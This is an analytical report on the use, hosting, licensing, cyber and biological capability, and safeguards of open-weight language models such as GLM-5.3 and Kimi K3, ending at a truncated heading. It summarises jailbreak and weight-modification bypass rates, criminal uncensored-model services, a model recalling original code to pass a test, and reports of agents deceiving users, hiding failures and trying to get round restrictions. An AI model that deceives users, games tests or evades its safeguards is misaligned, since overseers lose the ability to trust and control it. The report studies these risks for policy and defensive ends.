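OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens it handles for each model, which makes it the best public record of hosted use. In the week ending 22 November 2026 it handled 210 trillion, up from 7.18 trillion in the same week a year earlier. These are the figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, with the remainders worked out by subtraction:

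| Models | Tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, two versions | 80.4 | 38% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 12.2 | 6% |
| Hy4 flash (Tencent) | 10.2 | 5% |
| Two other Chinese models in the top nine | 8.4 | 4% |
| Three American models in the top nine | 19.2 | 9% |
| Everything else | 79.6 | 38% |

News reports often compare the Chinese total with the American one, in this case 111 trillion and 19 trillion. Those totals appear to cover only the nine most popular models, so the Chinese share of all traffic could be anywhere from 53 to about 90 percent.

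DeepSeek's lead is recent. Chu (2026) reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that V4.1-Flash was already first six weeks earlier, but with 41 trillion tokens. The four models behind it came from Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the top five in July included MiniMax and were all open-weight models. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, open-weight models account for 69.1 percent of the tokens he could classify.

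In July 2026, American companies sent about 58 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, up from less than 10 percent in early 2025 (华尔街见闻, *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*).

Qwen dominates downloads but is missing from the top of these rankings. Lambert and Brand found much the same in January 2026, when DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of the tokens among the leading open models and Xiaomi had 27.2 percent. Since Qwen's downloads are mostly of small models and DeepSeek's models are large, people seem to download models they can run themselves and rent access to models too large for their own hardware.

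OpenRouter is only one marketplace. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and companies' own servers. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a podcast summary, puts OpenRouter at 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens and says that it leans towards open models. The percentage is rough and the source is weak, but the lean makes sense, because a marketplace is more useful to a customer comparing ten hosts of the same open model than to one who only wants Claude and can buy it from Anthropic.

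Free promotions also inflate token counts, according to Dataconomy, and so do agents, which usually resend the conversation at every step. Dataconomy reports that agents produce more than half of OpenRouter's output tokens. A tool-only rule would therefore affect a large part of this traffic, even if most customers only chat.

### Servers that anyone can find

Estimates of how much companies run models on their own machines are mostly guesswork. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says more large firms want to put customised models on their own servers, according to 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). Download counts don't show how many have done so.

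Some self-hosted models can be counted because their owners have left them open to the internet. Ollama is a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone, and it has no password. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet's standard (IPv4) addresses for open Ollama servers every day for a year, up to February 2026. They found servers at 152,137 addresses over the year, but at only 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and about a quarter on just one.

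The security firms SentinelOne and Censys ran a similar scan. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 hosts over 293 days, about 23,000 of which produced most of the activity. Neither scan's total is the number of servers running at one time.

Hardly any of these servers run a strong agent. Xu and colleagues most often saw SmolLM2-135M, which takes up 271 megabytes and can do very little. The gpt-oss models made up 1.7 percent of their observations. SentinelLABS found that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, and that 72 percent of the quantised formats were 4-bit.

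SentinelLABS also found that 48 percent of hosts advertised tool calling. Ollama's label shows that a model can produce tool calls, much as a chat template does, but not whether anyone has connected a harness. The 48 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many of these servers could be running agents. SentinelLABS goes further than this evidence supports when it concludes that the systems were set up to act.

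Xu and colleagues found that ten cloud and hosting companies, led by Alibaba Cloud, accounted for 47 percent of their observations. They suggest that these companies could warn their customers or change the default settings. Asking the owners directly would probably achieve less, because when a security flaw had a fix, at most 2.9 percent of the affected addresses had been upgraded by the end of the year. Many owners evidently don't maintain their servers after setting them up, and they might not notice a new law.

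The two teams disagree about how many of the servers are in people's homes. SentinelLABS assigns 32 percent of hosts to home and telecom networks, and says that almost a fifth have no clear owner. Xu and colleagues could place only about 10 percent there, but they relied on the names that network operators assign to addresses, and 57 percent of the addresses had none. The difference matters because a cloud company can disable a customer's server, while a security team usually can't disable a computer in someone's house.

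Both scans also miss every properly configured server and every server that runs vLLM or another program instead. The total number of self-hosted models must be much larger, and nobody can scan for the rest.

### Licences that catch large hosts

Some developers want a share of what hosts earn. Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months. K3.1 Pro has the same threshold. Willison recalls that the earlier Kimi K2 licence only required big companies to display its name.

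Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A company that runs K3 only for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* reports that by August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their K3 revenue, but the three companies had not agreed.

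Alibaba's large Qwen3.8 has a similar clause with a $50 million threshold, according to *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash have the MIT licence instead, and the small Qwen3.8-27B has Apache 2.0. Both standard licences let anyone sell access to the model without asking, and require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices with any copies.

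Where a model runs affects what a government can do. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that American courts would let the government ban the use of a model that a company has only downloaded. The download might count as information, which some of the relevant powers exempt. A contract with Moonshot, however, is clearly a business transaction, which the government can block. It can also put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Interconnected makes the general point that earning revenue exposes a developer to regulation.

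The extra power covers the largest Kimi and Qwen models but not the MIT-licensed ones, and it works only on hosts that care about the licence.

### Saxe's "dark economy"

Shortly after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe predicted in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would start hosting open-weight models for each other. Until then, he argued, attackers who wanted a capable agent had to use a closed model, whose developer logged everything. If the developer later discovered them, the logs would expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model widely accepted as capable of long tasks, and it could run on eight H200s "in a warehouse somewhere". Saxe expected a market for private access and harnesses to develop, as one had for malware and stolen passwords.

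On 24 August the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for Luciferus, a chatbot without restrictions. The seller claimed to have their own 120-billion-parameter model, but Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it is a version of Qwen. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) lists forum prices of $35 to $75 a month and a separate offer of a private model with dedicated computing power, which is close to what Saxe described. When Sophos asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer, Luciferus wrote one. Sophos did not run the code, and writing a short program takes far less capability than breaking into a network as an agent.

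Another service was mostly a fraud on its own customers. The security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in Russia studied its leaked source code. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the service ran an open Mistral model with an instruction to pretend it had no limits. The advertised virus generator and network scanner did not exist, and the model mainly repeated published articles on security. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

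A third, called Kriminal, doesn't host its own models. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* cites researchers who found that Kriminal resells Grok, a closed model, and reaches Llama and Mistral models through OpenRouter. It therefore depends on ordinary companies that could cut it off.

The busier black market seems to be in access to closed models. According to 凤凰网, Hultquist's team found stolen or resold access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent, and some sellers promise to replace a login if the developer bans it. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network that illegally resells American models to customers in China. A criminal who can get one of the best closed models for a few percent of its price has less reason to pay for a weaker one, although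 the developer can still log what the criminal does.

Hultquist also says that some criminal and state-backed groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there. This fits Saxe's argument better than the chatbots do. These groups want both privacy and computing power.

So Saxe was right that criminals would sell access to open-weight models, but none of these illicit services is known to offer an agent as strong as GLM-5.2. However, six months is a short time, and the evidence is skewed toward services that advertise. A gang that rents a server for its own use has no reason to advertise, and it would be the hardest to detect.

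The company Abliteration.ai, for example, openly sells access to GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed, and presents it as a product for security testing (SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*).

### How much use could a rule on hosts affect?

A rule on hosts could probably reach most use of the strongest agents. K3.1 Pro needs more memory than a standard eight-chip server has, and even the cheaper models that lead OpenRouter's rankings are too big for nearly all personal computers. GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion parameters, needs about 160 gigabytes at 4 bits, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about 370, including its lookup tables. Nearly everyone who uses these models must therefore go through a developer, a host or a cloud company, unless they work for an organisation with its own servers. No source gives the size of that last group, so "most" is a judgement.

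The rule would also need to apply where the hosts are. If only the United States and Europe adopted it, a customer in Ohio could send the same requests to DeepSeek in China.

A rule on hosts would be much less effective for models the size of Qwen3.8-27B. The scans suggest that cloud companies could reach perhaps half of the exposed small-model servers, and exposed servers are only the carelessly configured minority of self-hosted ones. People who lost access to a large hosted agent could switch to a small one at home. It would be worse, particularly if heavily compressed, but nobody else could see or stop it.

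A rule on hosts would also be more likely to miss dangerous users than ordinary ones. Most of OpenRouter's customers have nothing to hide and would probably comply or switch to an assistant. Someone planning an attack has the strongest reason to leave and needs only one server. An eight-chip machine running GLM-5.2 for a criminal group would not visibly change any of these usage figures.

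## How capable are they at dangerous tasks?

A criminal group could run GLM-5.2 unnoticed, and how much that matters depends on what the model could do for them. Most of the public evidence is about computer attacks, because an evaluator can build a fake network and see whether a model gets through it. Biological weapons and loss of human control are much harder to test safely, and the evidence on them is thinner.

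### Thresholds and comparisons

A danger threshold is a capability level at which a developer or government says extra safeguards or restrictions are needed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets two, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks on attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it deploys a High model, and even during development for a Critical one.

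In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High capability in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High, but it could not rule that out.

Anthropic drew a less formal line in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general release. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of the main reasons was that the model was unusually good at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

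Developers write these thresholds for their own models and decide when a model has reached one, so OpenAI's levels do not bind Z.ai or Moonshot. Government evaluators such as AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, could apply a common standard, but they usually report which closed model a new release resembles, not whether it passes or fails. To find out whether an open-weight model is past a threshold, a reader usually has to identify the closed model it matches and look up how that model's developer treated it.

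CAISI compares models by combining several benchmarks into one scale. The method is based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Each task has a difficulty and each model has an ability, and an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91 percent of the time, while a model 200 points better has odds of about 3.2 to 1 and solves it 76 percent of the time. CAISI plots these abilities against release dates. An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the date when closed models first reached the same ability.

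### From DeepSeek-R1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later. It used CVE-Bench, which is built on recorded flaws in real software, and Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
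| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

DeepSeek more than doubled its Cybench score between R1 and V3.1, both released in 2025. CAISI judged K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, and its Cybench score was no better. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, beat Claude Opus 4 on Cybench's puzzles but trailed it by more than 24 points on a benchmark of flaws in real software, so either result alone would have been misleading about whether open-weight models had caught up.

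By the following summer CAISI was using harder tests, including ExploitBench and a set of 285 difficult competition challenges. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It scores points for up to 16 milestones on each task. The highest is arbitrary code execution, the ability to make the target run any code the attacker chooses.

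GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. It solved 39.3 percent of the competition challenges, while those three closed models solved between 48.4 and 70.5 percent. On the combined scale, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its cyber ability at about the level of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

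A faulty installation is unlikely to have distorted this result much, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. A more serious doubt is that GLM-5.2 may have been trained on public test material. It did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote. If the same is true of hacking, the real lag was longer than four months.

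### A simulated company network

AISI tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time, using its own tasks. Its 70 narrow tasks each test a particular skill. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

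An attack on a company requires many such skills in the right order, so AISI also uses cyber ranges. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network and must do the rest alone. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

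AISI plotted the steps each model completed against the tokens it spent, to see where each one got stuck. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. Then it stalled, finishing about as far along as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The plot can't show whether step 12 was too difficult for GLM-5.2 or whether the model could no longer manage a long plan. The difference matters for models already released, because a better harness might fix poor planning without changing the weights.

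V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best even at release. AISI's overall estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

The open-weight models were much cheaper, however. AISI estimated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range | One narrow task |
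|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The figures for narrow tasks compare Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro, on tasks that both models in the pair always solved. For the price of one Opus run on the network, an attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times, though the extra runs would achieve little if the model got stuck at the same place every time.

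Repeated attempts are more useful with a model that sometimes succeeds, as Kimi K3 did. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested K3 on the same network in July, just before Moonshot published the weights. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done this, and the most reliable of them did it in six or seven runs out of ten.

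A 10 percent success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can easily retry. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1, an attacker needs 22 runs for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. This estimate is rough because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

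Repeated attempts may be riskier for an attacker in a real company than in the test. The simulated network has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers deliberately left a route through it. A real company that notices the third failed attempt can shut the attacker out long before the twenty-second. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once a person had directed it to and given it initial access, but the test doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run bank.

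The security company Irregular also reached much the same view of K3. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multistage attack scenarios. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of these scenarios, whereas GLM-5.2 often made a start but never finished. Neither model solved anything in Irregular's hardest set, which involves open-ended searches for flaws in real targets.

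### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

K3's main weakness was building exploits. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. GLM-5.3, which came out about a month after K3's weights, did not have this weakness.

Japan's AI Safety Institute almost missed that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at producing attack code. On 2 October it had published a test of GLM-5.2 and concluded that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3, which initially scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the low score to GLM-5.3 never calling the tool that submits an exploit for grading in 32 of the 41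 tasks.

The institute changed three harness settings for handling the model's written reasoning, including one that sent earlier reasoning back to the model at each step. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, and Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison, scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier in eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached the top tier once, and GLM-5.2 never did. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost about $679, or under $17 each, and took 74 hours of running time.

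Other evaluators found similar scores. Z.ai's own result for GLM-5.3 was 54.4 percent, which Baptista and Chen report alongside a score of 78.0 for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16. The main ExploitBench scores, as percentages, are:

| Model | CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 21.0 | — |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | — | — |
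| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 32.6 | — |
| GLM-5.3 | 61 | 52.1 | 54.4 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | — | — |
| Mythos 5 | — | — | 78.0 |

CAISI counted the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3, while the Japanese institute made only one, which probably explains much of the difference between their scores of 61 and 52. The CAISI column also isn't good evidence that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview, since CAISI may not have given both models the same number of attempts. But an American agency, a Japanese agency and the Chinese developer all found that GLM-5.3 gets about half the available points or more, and they don't share a motive for reporting this.

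This agreement is useful when judging Anthropic's tests, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution over Mythos Preview was justified. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives these as 12 and 14 percent. If the attempts were independent, chance alone could easily produce a difference of six, so the two models were about equal on this test. That is unflattering to Anthropic, because Mythos Preview is restricted and GLM-5.3 is free to download.

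The newest closed models are still well ahead of open-weight ones. In a timed test by Z.ai, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. On CyScenarioBench, GLM-5.3 finished three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular found for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished nine of ten in a separate assessment. The scenarios were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

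Memorization may also have raised GLM-5.3's scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model had recalled the original code in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs examined. Comparing the altered code with the original makes a flaw much easier to spot. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. A flaw found this way is just as useful to an attacker, but the method works only on code the model has seen before, so success in this test is weak evidence of how it would perform on a company's private software.

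ExploitBench has a similar limitation, because public analyses of its 41 flaws already existed and GLM-5.3 may have learned from them. The Japanese institute adds that it tested V8 outside a complete browser. A complete browser has further barriers, so an attacker who controls V8 doesn't necessarily control the user's computer.

A later experiment came closer to an attack on real users. When Firefox's developers repair a security flaw, the repair can be public for a while before users receive the update that contains it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The victim would need to click only once. The repairs pointed to the flaws, so GLM-5.3 did not have to discover them, but it made them usable before ordinary users could protect themselves. Many people who could never have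 done this work or paid an expert to do it could afford $1,000.

### Why the lag estimates differ

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability range from about four months to about seven:

| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, combined scale | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 months |
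| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's results for GLM-5.2 show one reason why estimates of the lag differ. AISI tested the same weights in the same period and found a lag of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a long attack. Open-weight models seem to be closer to the frontier in knowledge and individual skills than in sustaining a long operation. Irregular reports much the same for K3 and attributes the remaining gap mostly to reliability over long runs. An average over many short tasks will therefore tend to give a shorter lag than a cyber range will. However, AISI considers its range results the weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

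Epoch AI and CAISI may disagree about GLM-5.3 only because they measure its lag from different dates. Z.ai published the weights in late August 2026, and CAISI's four-month lag, counted from then, goes back to late April, the month of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI published its estimate of six to seven months on 16 October. If Epoch AI counted from October, its estimate goes back to between mid-March and mid-April, which nearly matches CAISI's. If it counted from the August release, its estimate goes back to late January or February, and the two do disagree. A lag counted to the present day also grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open-weight model.

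The estimates also depend on which closed models are counted. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but let only selected defenders use it. An evaluator who includes it will find a higher frontier, and so a longer lag, than one who counts only models that anyone could buy.

The published lag may also overstate how far behind the frontier an attacker is if the closed developers would block them. In its capability comparisons, CAISI tested the American models with the developers' outer layer of safeguards turned off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. A criminal can't normally buy them in that condition, but anyone can run GLM-5.3 on their own server. The most capable model such an attacker can use may well be an open-weight one.

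Every estimate puts the lag of open-weight models at well under a year, and AISI found that it was shrinking. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI warned that its new estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated that jump in exploit-building the following month, but it completed three of 13 scenarios, which suggests that open-weight models are taking longer to catch up on long attacks.

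### Biology and autonomy

For biological weapons, the most direct experiment on an open-weight model is the misuse test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss more than a year ago, before releasing it. The company described the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its researchers used reinforcement learning, much as a determined, well-funded misuser might, to train one copy of the model on biological tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

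The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. In biology, they were at most slightly better than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the danger.

OpenAI's method was sound because it tested what the weights could be made to do, not just how they behaved on release. But its conclusion was about 2025, and GLM-5.2 and its successors are much stronger. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals intact, so those results are closer to a minimum for the model's dangerous capability than to the worst case OpenAI was looking for.

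The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's general science results fit this finding. GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Opus 4.8's 90.9 percent. However, CAISI's test of sensitive biological questions measured only whether GLM-5.2 would answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

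In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help a novice trying to make a biological or similar weapon. If SaferAI is correct, GLM-5.2 is probably past that threshold. It probably has more knowledge than Opus 4 did. But Anthropic's decision was also a precaution, and none of these results shows that a novice using GLM-5.2 would succeed in a laboratory, where practical skill matters a great deal.

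In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with similar thresholds. Yellow lines serve as early warnings, and red lines mark risks the two organisations consider intolerable. The laboratory then tested a range of models, including open-weight ones. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or for uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication, in which an AI copies itself to other machines.

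The cyber part of that verdict is out of date. A July 2025 model could not have finished a 32-step network attack, since no model could get through even Irregular's shorter list of scenarios until the end of that year. The laboratory's warning about self-replication is harder to update. Muse Glimmer has since installed copies of itself on new hardware, but a person asked it to. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control on its own.

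### Which thresholds have they crossed?

GLM-5.3 has reached the capability threshold that Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because it could build complete exploits, and GLM-5.3 built them almost as often in Anthropic's own test. The scores from Japan, CAISI and Z.ai make it unlikely that this result was due only to Anthropic's test setup.

Whether these models meet OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is less clear. AISI found GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High, so OpenAI would presumably have treated GLM-5.2 the same way if it had made it. But OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex that way as a precaution, and the written definition requires more. One way to meet it is to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, but K3's only success was against a network with no defenders. The other is to automate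 both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. GLM-5.3 can clearly exploit flaws, but the strongest results involve flaws that people had already found. A cautious government would treat GLM-5.3 as past the threshold, although there is no strict proof that it is.

None of the evaluations shows an open-weight model at OpenAI's Critical level, which requires success against many well-defended systems. It is still unclear whether any open-weight model has reached the biological thresholds, because the evidence is mostly comparisons with closed models whose own status was uncertain. No one has shown one of these models spreading against its operators' wishes.

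In these evaluations, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The Japanese institute's first run underestimated GLM-5.3 by a factor of nearly 14, and a few changes to the harness corrected this. An attacker with the weights can keep trying different settings for as long as they like. The evaluations also cover only models released before Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a considerably better agent than K3 or GLM-5.3.

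## What safeguards do they carry, and what misuse has been recorded?

GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as well as a model that Anthropic held back. A government would worry less about this if GLM-5.3 reliably refused to build them for criminals. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but an open-weight model lacks most of the other protections around a closed one.

### Which safeguards come with the file

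If someone asks a closed model to break into a hospital's network, the model will probably refuse because its developer trained it to. If it doesn't, a classifier, a separate model that checks requests and replies, may block either one. The developer may also limit the most dangerous functions to security professionals who have proved their identity.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only its refusal training, without the developer's classifier, monitoring or bans. A company that hosts the model can add its own classifier, but customers who dislike it can use the model elsewhere.

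Developers can also build a safeguard into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data before the model learns from it. This safeguard doesn't rely on a refusal that the user could switch off, but someone with the right data and enough computing power could train the missing skill back in.

### How often the refusals hold

CAISI sent 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts shared to get around refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

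CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. These tasks don't mention a victim, and professional security testers do the same work legitimately. GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to stop few people other than those who say they are criminals. Kimi K3 also did not refuse the offensive tasks evaluators gave it.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI treats all these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals.

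In Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3*, a post on the blog of the web host Donweb, lists the success rates of the three techniques as 64, 92 and 100 percent.

The 100 percent figure came from a modified copy of the weights. Claude's customers can't modify its weights, so that figure mostly reflects Z.ai's decision to publish the model's weights. The 64 percent figure is a better guide to how well Z.ai trained the model to refuse. The modified copy refused only 2 to 12 percent of harmful requests on three standard tests, and it lost almost none of its ability. According to Anthropic, several developers had published similar copies within days of the release.

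No code ran in these simulations, so they measured only whether the model would cooperate with an attacker. The exploit tests are better evidence of whether an attack would work.

### Z.ai's delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks. It wanted to finish safety evaluations and security hardening first, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Meanwhile, it limited the most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports.

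Z.ai had partly caused the problem itself. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company trained the model to find security flaws and unintentionally more than doubled its score for exploiting them.

The delay gave Z.ai's partners a head start of about two weeks, while defenders with access to Mythos Preview had more than four months before a comparable model became free to download. The limits on sensitive functions ended in practice when the weights came out, because anyone could then run the model without proving their identity. A month later, Anthropic's researchers could still get past the refusals most of the time, despite any hardening Z.ai had done.

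Developers can also delay releasing weights for commercial reasons. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Florian Brand says that developers increasingly keep a few weeks of exclusive access before publishing weights. Z.ai used its two weeks for testing, but a regulator shouldn't assume that every gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights is a safety measure.

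### Moonshot's missing data

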